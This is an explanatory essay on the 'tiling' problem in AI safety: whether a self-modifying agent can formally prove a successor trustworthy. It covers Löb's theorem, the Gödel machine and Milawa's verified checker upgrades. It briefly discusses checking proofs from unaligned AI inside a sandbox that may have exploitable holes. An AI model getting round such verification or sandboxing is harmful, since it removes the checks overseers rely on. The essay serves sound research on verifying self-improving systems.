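# Turning informal arguments for trusting better reasoning into proofs a machine can check

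## Four informal arguments for trusting a better reasoner, and what a machine needs to check one

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to work for it, has to decide how much to rely on the result. The agent making this decision is the parent, and the improved reasoner, often the parent's own next version, is the successor. Logicians and AI safety researchers have studied this decision since about 2013, mostly under the name "tiling". An agent tiles if it preserves its relevant features when given the chance to change itself or build successors, as each tile on a floor repeats the pattern of the last.

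Most people readily agree that an agent should trust a successor that works as it does, only better. Turning this idea into a theorem that a computer can verify has been hard, partly because the most direct formal version is contradictory and partly because real reasoners have limited time. In *Abram Demski*, a page for the MATS research training programme, Demski argues that the effort is worthwhile because a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Nobody can prove safety without assumptions, but one can keep track of the assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. Demski starts with the simpler but already difficult case of an agent that trusts itself, and hopes to work towards the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems.

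### The beacon and the faster successor

Suppose agent A guards a beacon. A may always do nothing, but it may take any other action only when it has a proof, in a fixed formal theory T, that the beacon will survive. Finding proofs takes A a long time, so it passes up many harmless actions. An engineer then offers A a successor, B, which uses the same theory and follows the same rule but finds in minutes proofs that would take A weeks.

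A could keep control and use B as an adviser, acting whenever B reports a proof, or it could hand control over to B entirely. Handing over control is itself an action, so A would first need a proof that the beacon survives it, and that proof would have to cover whatever B does afterwards. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an arrangement close to the adviser one, in which a machine M, allowed to act once it has verified a certain sentence, builds an assistant M′ that proves theorems in M's own system.

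### What A might say in B's favour

The simplest argument is that B uses the same rules of proof as A, so B's conclusions are as good as A's. The *tiling agents* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared, describes trust in these terms. If every agent in a chain of successors has the same axioms, the first agent trusts the rest when it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true. A doesn't need to know how B searches for proofs. The premise that turns out to be difficult is that A must regard its own conclusions as true, since otherwise being "as good as A's" means little.

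A second argument is that B reaches only conclusions I could have reached, but faster. This sounds even safer, because B seems to add nothing new. The difficulty is with the words "could have". Weaver considers a machine that has a short proof that a proof of some sentence exists, while the proof itself is astronomically long. The machine knows how the long computation would come out but cannot act without carrying it out. Speed may also do harm if the shared rules are flawed. If T proved a false sentence about the beacon, A might never find the proof in its working life, whereas B might find it in the first week.

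A could instead point to B's record. B has answered a thousand questions, A has checked the answers, and all of them were right. A does not need to understand B at all to make this argument, which is probably why it is popular in engineering. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code. Developers favour extending the versions with the best benchmark scores, assuming that these will lead to good further modifications. The paper reports a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for self-improvement, so a record of one kind of success can be poor evidence of another. Demski worries more generally that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be robust, and often do so deliberately. A formal version of the argument also needs probabilities for mathematical claims that A has not yet settled. Logical inductors,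 algorithms described in a later section, are one way to supply them.

The last argument is that B will choose better than A because it knows more and wants the same things. Unlike the appeal to shared rules, this argument allows B to learn facts that A's theory cannot establish, so it covers more of what people mean by a better reasoner. It also requires a definition of wanting the same thing, which is easy to give for a guard who cares only about a beacon, but not in general. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, that an agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants. Such an agent cannot easily guarantee that a successor will pursue the same goals.

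### Believing that a program will play to win

Each of these arguments asks A to trust B without a list of what B will do. A could hardly have such a list, because if it could work out all of B's actions in advance, it would already reason as well as B and would not need B. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises their case that a self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms.

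The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying its moves. Its programmers therefore could not foresee its exact moves once they had made it stronger than themselves. But according to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, they could reason about how the program searched through possible continuations, and this gave them a justified belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

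The belief that Deep Blue will win goes beyond a forecast of its moves, as a thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows. At each turn, an observer gives a probability for every legal move that Deep Blue might make. With twenty legal moves and no insight, the observer can give each one 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On any given turn the observer has the same expectations about both players' next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move from Deep Blue also suggests that it found something good, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

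The principle fails in games simple enough for everyone to play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses. A reader commenting under Arbital's entry raises a better objection: a person with enough paper could carry out each step of Deep Blue's program by hand and so predict its moves exactly. That is correct, and it shows that the principle is about reasoners with limited time, since the prediction would arrive long after the game was over.

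For the beacon, the principle means that A has to prove a general sentence, "for every action a, if B takes a, then the beacon survives a", because A cannot go through B's future actions one at a time. Yudkowsky states this as a rule that a parent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers (phrases such as "for every action" or "there is an action").

### Why limited time matters

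*Belief and Incompleteness*, an abstract from the research institute SRI, describes two chess programs that decide not to play. The second program tells the first that it knows the rules. Because the rules determine whether White can force a win, the first concludes that the second must know the answer. The second reaches the same conclusion about itself, and they agree that there is no reason to play. But no foreseeable computer could search the whole game. The programs wrongly assume that whoever believes something also knows everything that follows from it.

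Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and ordinary probability theory requires it. If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. So a reasoner that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, a Bayesian (a reasoner who follows the rules of probability exactly) knows the consequences of all its beliefs.

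An omniscient A would have no use for B, because it would already know every theorem of T and, if it knew B's program and circumstances, each of B's actions. Demski and Garrabrant observe that for such a reasoner, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing one particular optimal policy that it can predict in advance, so trusting is no different from predicting. Expected utility theory as it stands, in which an agent picks the action with the best probability-weighted outcome, therefore does not reflect the Vingean principle. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that reason by formal proof, which know only the theorems they have found so far. They did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but, as MIRI reports, they thought proof was the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

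A lacks the time to work out some things that follow from what it knows. Many papers call this logical uncertainty. Demski prefers the term computational uncertainty, which is clearer because A may have no doubt about the laws of logic.

### From an argument to a checked proof

An informal argument can persuade even when its main terms are vague. "As good as mine" might mean that B's conclusions are true, that A would accept them, or that they are right about as often as A's. A mathematician proving a theorem on paper has to pick one of these meanings, state the definitions and premises exactly, and derive the conclusion, but can leave routine steps to a competent reader. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step.

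*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact example of the definitions such a project needs. It identifies each agent with a program and each program with a number, since any finite piece of code can be encoded as one. A function J gives each program a score, and program q is better than program p when J(q) > J(p). The main theorem uses a deliberately crude score, in which J(p) is 1 if p, run on the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a procedure V that looks at p and a proposed replacement q, and always stops and either accepts or rejects q. V is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. With these definitions, "no automatic reviewer can be perfect" becomes the precise claim that no gate is both sound and complete, which the paper proves.

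The same paper also shows how a written argument can leave out steps that a machine needs. The argument uses a procedure that transforms one program into another, and Moser and colleagues say that it exists by "standard effective programming operations". A specialist will accept this at once, but for a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, someone has to construct the transformation or find a library theorem that supplies it. Moser and colleagues prove their three main theorems in the proof assistant Lean and give ordinary written proofs of two further propositions, one about gates that use randomness and one about repeated updates.

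This extra work can expose problems that were not visible in the theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Fallenstein's view that studying only the mathematics might lead researchers to misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. When Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one of the theoretical proposals in the proof assistant HOL4, they met difficulties that had not been obvious from earlier theoretical work.

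To check an argument about A and B, a machine needs a formal language that can describe programs, actions and the state of the beacon. It needs definitions of A, B and "better" in that language, where "better" perhaps means that B finds every proof A finds in no more steps. It also needs the premises, including how actions affect the beacon, and a derivation that the kernel accepts. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks proofs. The rest of the software can use any method to search for a proof, because a correct kernel rejects any invalid derivation the search produces.

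The kernel still has to be right, and users have to take that partly on trust. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, stresses in *The State of Lean* that the kernel is small and that users can export proofs and check them independently. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself, which can verify all of Lean's mathematical library but runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original. Carneiro also proved parts of the kernel correct. For risky cases, which according to Lean's manual include proofs from unaligned AI, users can run a tool called comparator. It checks that a submitted proof establishes the requested statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. Its guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the sandbox around the untrusted code has no exploitable holes. If users switch on a second kernel,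 only one of the two has to be correct. Neither Lean4Lean nor comparator can check whether the definitions capture the meaning of the informal argument.

### Statements about proofs

A formal version of the argument from shared rules needs sentences about proofs as well as about numbers and beacons. For example, "17 is prime" means that no number from 2 to 16 divides 17, and a theory of arithmetic T can prove it with fifteen divisions. The sentence "T proves that 17 is prime" is about a proof. It means that there is a finite list of formulas ending with "17 is prime", in which each formula is an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by T's rules. Since we can encode formulas and lists of formulas as numbers, this is also a sentence of arithmetic, and we can reason about it in T.

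A sentence of this kind is a provability statement. For any sentence φ, □φ abbreviates "T proves φ", so it mentions φ without asserting it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, mark this distinction by putting φ in quotation corners and representing it as a code number or a tree of symbols.

The reflection schema is the assumption, for every sentence φ, that

□φ → φ

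or in words, if T proves φ, then φ is true. Some instances cost nothing. T proves "if T proves that 17 is prime, then 17 is prime" because it can prove that 17 is prime in the first place. Others say a great deal. Put "0 = 1" for φ. Since 0 = 1 is false, the instance amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. Weaver makes the same observation about the schema in general.

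B acts only when it has a proof in T that the beacon survives. So A can show, for any action a that B takes, that □(the beacon survives a). But A's own rule requires the sentence without the box. To remove the box, A needs the matching instance of the reflection schema for each action, though it cannot list the actions beforehand and may have no proof of its own about them. Löb's theorem, the subject of the next section, determines which of those instances T can prove.

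## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy

No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove the reflection schema for itself, so A cannot use the argument from shared rules to justify handing over control. Defining the two agents precisely makes it clear where the argument fails.

### Agents that check a proof before acting

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls agents like A and B suggester-verifier agents. Such an agent has a suggester, a verifier, and a default action for each possible observation. The suggester is a program, possibly a very clever one that nobody fully trusts, that looks for an action better than the default. It returns either an error or an action with a formal proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. The verifier checks the proof.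 If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

In the general version, "at least as good" compares expected utilities. The suggester has to prove

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d(o))

where o is the observation, a the suggested action and d(o) the default. T needs only a definition of EU, and the agent never has to compute its value. For the beacon, the default is to do nothing, and a simpler sentence S(a), "action a is safe for the beacon", can replace the inequality.

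This design lets engineers use a suggester they do not understand. A bad suggester can waste time, but it cannot get an unsafe action past a correct verifier unless T proves a false sentence about safety. So anyone who believes T's theorems should believe that the agent does at least as well as its default. Fallenstein and Soares first give this argument in ordinary mathematical prose, outside T. They then ask whether the agent can give the same argument inside T for a successor of the same design.

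### The argument from shared rules in six steps

Suppose A has B's source code and wants to prove in T that B will take only safe actions. As before, □S(a) means "T proves S(a)". For any action a, the argument runs as follows.

1. If B takes a, then a is the default or B's verifier has accepted a proof of S(a). A can read this off B's code.
2. If B's verifier has accepted a proof of S(a), then □S(a). This also follows from the code, since the verifier accepts only valid proofs.
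3. So if B takes a, then a is the default or □S(a).
4. The default is safe. This is a premise about the beacon.
5. If □S(a), then S(a). *This is the step from "B proved the action safe" to "the action is safe".*
6. So if B takes a, then S(a).

Line 6 is all that A needs if the handover does no harm apart from what B does later. The argument also satisfies the Vingean principle, because every line is about all actions and A never predicts a particular one.

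Line 5 is the reflection schema, restricted to claims about safety. It is the only line about T itself, and it does not depend on B being faster, so A would need the same line to approve an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its code unchanged as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent, so A needs line 5 even to justify leaving its own code unchanged.

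### Löb's theorem, line by line

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove an instance of the reflection schema only when it can prove φ anyway. The proof uses three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T has enough arithmetic to check it.
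- Distribution: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can put them together and add one line to get ψ, and T can verify that this always works.
- Internal necessitation: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem of T.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. Because formulas have code numbers, a standard construction called the diagonal lemma gives, for any φ, a sentence L for which T proves

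L ↔ (□L → φ)

So L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines in turn:

1. □φ → φ. This is the supposition.
2. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has just proved line 2, so by necessitation it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). Distribution moves the box in line 3 inwards.
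5. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ). This is distribution again, for a different pair of sentences.
6. □L → (□□L → □φ). Lines 4 and 5 join end to end.
7. □L → □□L. This is internal necessitation.
8. □L → □φ. Line 7 supplies the □□L that line 6 asks for.
9. □L → φ. Line 8 leads from □L to □φ, and line 1 leads from □φ to φ.
10. L. Line 9 is what L asserts, so the other direction of the equivalence gives L.
11. □L. T has proved L, so necessitation applies.
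12. φ. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

The proof does not use its first line until line 9. Before then, T has proved only that if L is provable then φ is provable, which is harmless and holds for every φ. The problem arises when T can infer φ from "φ is provable".

If φ is the contradiction 0 = 1, the supposition means that T is consistent, and by the theorem, a T that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a logic course text, states that no axiomatisable, consistent and sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency.

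The box in the twelve-line derivation can mean something other than "provable". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the derivation to operators for knowledge and belief, and shows that several standard logics of these, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences like L. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. Critch (2016) gives a version for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which a later section discusses.

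### What happens if T simply assumes that its proofs are right

An engineer might respond by making line 5 of the argument for B an axiom of T. Fallenstein and Soares note that a theory can extend standard set theory and contain the reflection schema for itself. But by Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every sentence.

Let d be the action of destroying the beacon. The schema gives □S(d) → S(d), which is line 1 of the derivation, and the derivation ends in S(d), "destroying the beacon is safe". If a suggester submitted this proof, the verifier would correctly find that each step follows from T's axioms and rules, and A would be free to destroy the beacon. Restricting the schema to safety claims does not help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately and S(d) is a safety claim.

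Two quick repairs also fail. One is to change what A has to prove. Let W(a) mean "S(a), or T proves W(a)", and let A take any action for which it proves W(a). T can then prove that □W(a) implies W(a), because this follows from the definition. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves W(a) for every action a, safe or not.

The other repair lets A act on proofs of "if T is consistent, then a is safe". A commenter in *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, pointed out that such an agent could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying. To approve a successor with the same rule, A would have to vouch for actions whose proofs already assume that T is consistent, and the consistency of T alone is too weak a premise for that.

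Fallenstein and Soares also describe what they call the procrastination paradox, in which too much self-trust undermines an agent's plans. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or leave everything unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. In a theory with its own reflection schema, this reasoning becomes a formal proof. In ordinary set theory the proof fails at the step from "proved" to "true", and the agent presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle must therefore also avoid the paradox.

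### How the problem entered AI safety

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty for self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft and named it the Löbian obstacle. In their setup, a parent agent A₁ has a goal G and is considering building a successor A₀. Before building it, A₁ has to prove that every action A₀ takes will either achieve G or make no important difference. From A₀'s design, A₁ can show that A₀ takes an action only after proving that the action meets this condition. The obstacle arises when A₁ tries to infer that the action does meet the condition, because A₀ uses the same theory as A₁.

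The beacon story leaves out part of what tiling requires. A₀ must also be able to approve a successor of its own by the same criterion, and so must that successor. A trick that lets A₁ trust A₀ once is therefore not enough.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft, explains why the work uses proofs rather than testing, which is much more common. If every self-modification carries a small, independent chance of disaster, the risk adds up over a long series. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein says that keeping the risk of each rewrite below one in 100 billion would be enough to be 99 per cent sure of success after a very large number of rewrites. Nobody can establish a risk that small by running trials, particularly for a system that will become far more capable than its testers.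 A proof depends on its axioms, and if they are true, they stay true for every later rewrite.

The post says that realistic AI would work very differently. It compares the project to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That description would not have produced Deep Blue, but someone unable to give it would be confused about chess. The analogy, which the post says might not hold, is a fair reason to study the simple case, but it is not evidence that real systems will face the obstacle.

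### The Gödel machine

A decade earlier, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had described a program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it is to maximise. The searcher goes through candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new code at a given time yields more utility than leaving the present code running. The program then makes the switch, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

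Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. A target theorem establishes this because keeping the present code also keeps the proof searcher running, so the utility of that choice already accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later.

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs a stronger assumption. It goes from "the axioms prove that switching is better" to "switching is better", the same step as line 5 in the argument for B, and consistent axioms can prove false statements. For example, if T is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent". Axioms that misdescribe the processor could be consistent too. The optimality theorem therefore needs to assume that the target theorems the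 machine proves are true. People may reasonably believe this about well-chosen axioms, but the machine cannot prove it in general from those same axioms.

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites won't be destructive because a Gödel machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, with all later consequences included. This guarantee depends on such a proof existing, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that in the most ordinary case it does not. If the new code is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the proof has to rule out the possibility that the new machine's verifier will accept nonsense, which requires showing that the axioms are consistent.

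They find a second difficulty in evaluating the option of keeping the present code. That code is also a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove from its axioms that they are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine could verify any policy and might happen to verify the best one. So it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite be no worse, but the same problem arises for any rewrite that falls short of the best policy.

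Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. His example of an easy case is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Fallenstein and Soares's argument seems weaker here, because if the new program provably does everything the old one would have done, only sooner, it would also have any luck the old one might have had. Their objection is strongest against rewrites that change which actions the machine will consider.

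Some later systems keep the name but do not use proofs. The *Darwin Godel Machine* edits its own code and tests the results on benchmarks. It scored 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, while a version whose modifying agent stayed fixed scored 39.0 per cent. This evidence comes from a track record and does not depend on line 5.

### "Just require a proof"

Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student who worked on program verification, doubted that the obstacle deserved so much attention. In 2013, in comments under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem, and that researchers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs.

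Paul Christiano replied that we still have no formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people do reason this way, we do not fully understand it.

Steinhardt then proposed that a program replacing the function it uses to pick actions could choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups, overestimate the possible moves between groups, and check the resulting finite system mechanically. More generally, one could require a proof that every proposed modification is safe. This would exclude some modifications that are safe but not provably so, which Steinhardt thought an acceptable loss.

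Fallenstein answered that this was the "obvious" strategy from which MIRI's work started. The difficulty did not come from safe modifications that happen to lack proofs. Steinhardt trusted the first program because it would accept only modifications that came with a proof, and assumed that a modification with a proof would be safe. Yet Steinhardt agreed that the program could not approve a successor by the same reasoning, and called the attempt naive. Fallenstein thought that the reasoning was fine and that the program should be able to use it. The first AI in a chain cannot study the design of the millionth, which a much smarter predecessor will build on principles nobody has discovered yet. It can only argue that each AI in the chain builds only safe AIs.

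Steinhardt still wanted an example from a real system, and said that experience with verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, since nobody knew how to write a self-improving AI that acts in the real world. Fallenstein granted that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it could give enough confidence for a long series of rewrites. Steinhardt agreed that this was the main disagreement, and expected that some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning would avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem and be safe enough.

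Fallenstein was right on the narrower point that a rule requiring proofs makes line 5 necessary as soon as the agent has to justify a successor that follows the same rule. The exchange did not settle how often a real system would face this situation. Steinhardt's method works when the parent can analyse the successor in detail, so the obstacle matters mainly for successors too complex to analyse that way.

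### What A can and cannot prove

If T is consistent, it cannot prove the reflection schema for itself. It can prove only those instances whose conclusions it can already prove. So A cannot use the argument from shared rules to endorse B. For some successors, no other argument in T works either, as Christiano noted of programs that search for proofs. Suppose B eventually carries out every action that T proves safe, and T can prove this from B's code. Then T proves that B will destroy the beacon if □S(d) holds. If T also proved that B takes only safe actions, T would prove □S(d) → S(d), and so by Löb's theorem it would prove that destroying the beacon is safe.

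None of this makes T's theorems doubtful, and A can still prove that a particular action is safe. If B finds a proof that lighting the lamp is safe and sends it to A, A can check the proof and light the lamp. A does not need the general claim that whatever B proves is true, because it has the proof itself. So B can safely advise A even when A cannot justify handing over control. Weaver likewise distinguishes permission for one action from general permission to delegate, which requires the first agent to affirm every judgement the second might make.

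A can also approve a successor whose theory is sufficiently weaker than T, but in a chain built this way each agent's theory is weaker than the last. The obstacle applies only to agents that must prove their actions good. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Reasoning with probabilities does not guarantee good behaviour either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and others, designed to avoid the obstacle, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

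Finally, A can compare two programs without proving that either is safe. Another commenter in the 2013 thread asked whether an AI with a strict safety module would refuse to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Löb's theorem doesn't require it to refuse. A may be unable to prove that its present program is safe, and therefore unable to prove that the new one is, but it can prove that both routines return the same list for every input. That proof can be enough if the rule for accepting changes requires only that the new program do as well as the old.

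## Upgrades that a proof checker can already verify

The comparison that lets A replace a sorting routine also lets it replace a more delicate part, the program that checks proofs. It makes precise the argument that B reaches only conclusions A could have reached, but faster. Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa around this idea, and Nada Amin has applied a similar rule to a programming language that can change itself. In both cases, a machine checks the argument before the change takes effect.

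### One handover in Milawa

A useful theorem prover has to be sophisticated, and sophisticated programs tend to have bugs. Davis (2007), in *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, proposed starting with a checker so simple that a good programmer or mathematician could review it in a few hours. This checker would then check a proof that a far more capable prover is sound. Davis compared having the capable prover prove its own soundness to "asking someone if they ever lie" and saw no point in it.

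Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe the finished system. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of code in the language Lisp, and the first 800 define the original checker, known as Level 1. Level 1 accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the primitive rules of the logic, which makes them very long. The kernel also has a "switch" command, which replaces the current checker with one that the user has defined. The kernel obeys this command only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim". Write N(x, φ) for "the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ", and let □φ mean here that Level 1 accepts some proof of φ. The claim is then, for every x and φ,

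N(x, φ) → □φ

In the first handover, from Level 1 to Level 2, the new checker adds 26 rules. One of them goes from "P or Q" to "Q or P" in a single step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it does have a rule called cut, which takes "P or Q" and "not P or R" and gives "Q or R". It can therefore reach the same conclusion in three lines:

1. P or Q. This is given.
2. Not P or P. A primitive rule allows this line for any P.
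3. Q or P. This is cut applied to lines 1 and 2, with P in the place of R.

Davis covered every P and Q at once by writing a short program, called a builder, that turns any Level 1 proof of "P or Q" into a Level 1 proof of "Q or P". The builder is a function in Milawa's own logic, so Milawa can prove theorems about it. These theorems show that the builder's output is a well-formed proof with the right conclusion, and that Level 1 accepts it. So whenever Level 2 accepts a use of the new rule and the premise has a Level 1 proof, the conclusion has one too. Similar theorems for the other 25 rules yield the fidelity claim for whole proofs.

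After the switch, Level 2 can take the short step without anyone running the builder, because the theorem guarantees that the longer proof exists. Weaver's machine had to find a proof before it could act, even when it could prove that one existed.

The proof of this first fidelity claim used 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, although about four fifths of the definitions and theorems were general groundwork. Early in the project, there were serious doubts about whether anyone could produce the proof.

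### Eleven levels

A proof that the complete prover is sound was still too large for Level 2, so Davis added more checkers, each verified with the help of the one before. Each new checker had to make later proofs much shorter but stay simple enough for the previous checker to verify. The last, Level 11, can apply a whole sequence of the prover's automatic methods as one step.

To show the effect, Davis and Myreen had the system construct the same proof at every level. The proof concerns Milawa's evaluator, which works out, for example, that the factorial of 5 is 120. They measured the proofs' sizes in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

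| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later methods | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

An attempt to construct a Level 1 version failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller, and checking time fell from nearly nine hours to under three minutes. The gain varies from proof to proof, and a level can be slower than the one before it. On this example, Level 5 took 3,120 seconds, longer than Level 4.

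The fidelity claim does not require the successor to improve on the original. As Davis and Myreen point out, a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install. So Milawa proves the first half of the informal argument, that the successor reaches only conclusions the original could have reached. The evidence for the second half, that it reaches them faster, comes from measurements.

These figures compare Milawa with its own very laborious starting point. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, doubted that such upgrades were necessary in practice. The alternative is to leave proof-finding programs unverified and have a small kernel check every primitive step. Harrison tried this with a method he chose because it seemed particularly unsuited to the approach, and it ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation. Davis and Myreen accept that provers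 of this kind have some advantages over Milawa, including more concise logics and the ability to discard intermediate steps. Milawa is therefore good evidence that a machine can verify upgrades to its own checker, but weaker evidence that theorem provers in general need such upgrades.

### Why Löb's theorem does not prevent the handover

A could not approve B because T could not prove the step "if □S(a), then S(a)" in general. The fidelity claim does not need this step. It concludes that φ has a Level 1 proof, which Milawa can prove by examining how the new checker works. If the new checker is an exact copy of Level 1, the claim is trivial because x is the required proof.

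The kernel eventually records φ itself as a theorem, so it has to get from □φ to φ. Harrison explains why this step can be legitimate by distinguishing an axiom from a rule. The reflection schema covers every φ, including those nobody has proved, whereas a reflection rule allows the step from □φ to φ only once the theory has proved □φ.

Davis's 2007 plan used such a rule. Suppose that the new checker has accepted some particular x as a proof of φ. Then, in outline, the old system could reason as follows:

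1. N(x, φ) → □φ. This is an instance of the fidelity claim.
2. N(x, φ). The system can confirm this by running the new checker on x.
3. □φ. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. φ. This is the reflection rule applied to line 3.

The finished kernel has no reflection rule. After switching to a new checker, it runs that checker and accepts the result, but the justification is much the same as for a reflection rule.

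The rule in line 4 is safe if the theory is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number really does exist. The sentence □φ has this form, because it means that some number encodes a proof of φ. So if a 1-consistent theory proves □φ, there really is a proof of φ, and φ was already a theorem. The rule makes proofs shorter without adding any theorems.

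Ordinary consistency isn't enough to make the reflection rule safe. If T is consistent, it remains consistent when the false axiom "T is inconsistent" is added. But the extended theory proves □(0 = 1), and the reflection rule would turn that into a proof of 0 = 1.

A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove its own 1-consistency, which is a stronger claim. Milawa therefore proves only that Level 11 is trustworthy if Level 1 is. The claim that Level 1 is trustworthy needs support from outside the system.

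Harrison also notes a difficulty with reasoning about the enlarged system from within. Once a theory has a reflection rule, a formal description of its proofs should include uses of that rule. This gives a new notion of provability, and a reflection rule based on that notion gives another. By Löb's theorem, no single notion with the usual properties can cover them all. Milawa avoids this regress because every fidelity claim is about Level 1, whichever checker is in use. For example, when Level 2 accepts the claim for Level 3, it accepts a proof that Level 3 approves only what Level 1 could prove.

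### Where the trust in Level 1 comes from

Davis at first relied on people reading the code. Later, Davis and Myreen verified the kernel in HOL4, a separate proof assistant with a stronger logic. In HOL4 they could define what it means for a formula of Milawa's logic to be true, and prove that the logic's rules lead only to true formulas. They also proved that the kernel follows those rules, and that its switch command installs a new checker only if everything the checker accepts is provable by the original rules. They did not verify Levels 2 to 11 separately in HOL4, because Milawa verifies them itself as it starts up.

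The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after a switch the computer runs a compiled program that is supposed to compute that function. In 1995 Harrison observed that every existing system went from function to program by a simple translation, without a complete formal justification. Davis and Myreen therefore wrote Jitawa, a new Lisp system to run Milawa, and verified Jitawa's 8,200 lines of x86 machine code.

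The final HOL4 theorem combines these results to show that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or finishes having printed only true formulas as theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this, but Milawa completes all its upgrades without one, in about five days. The whole project took around four person-years.

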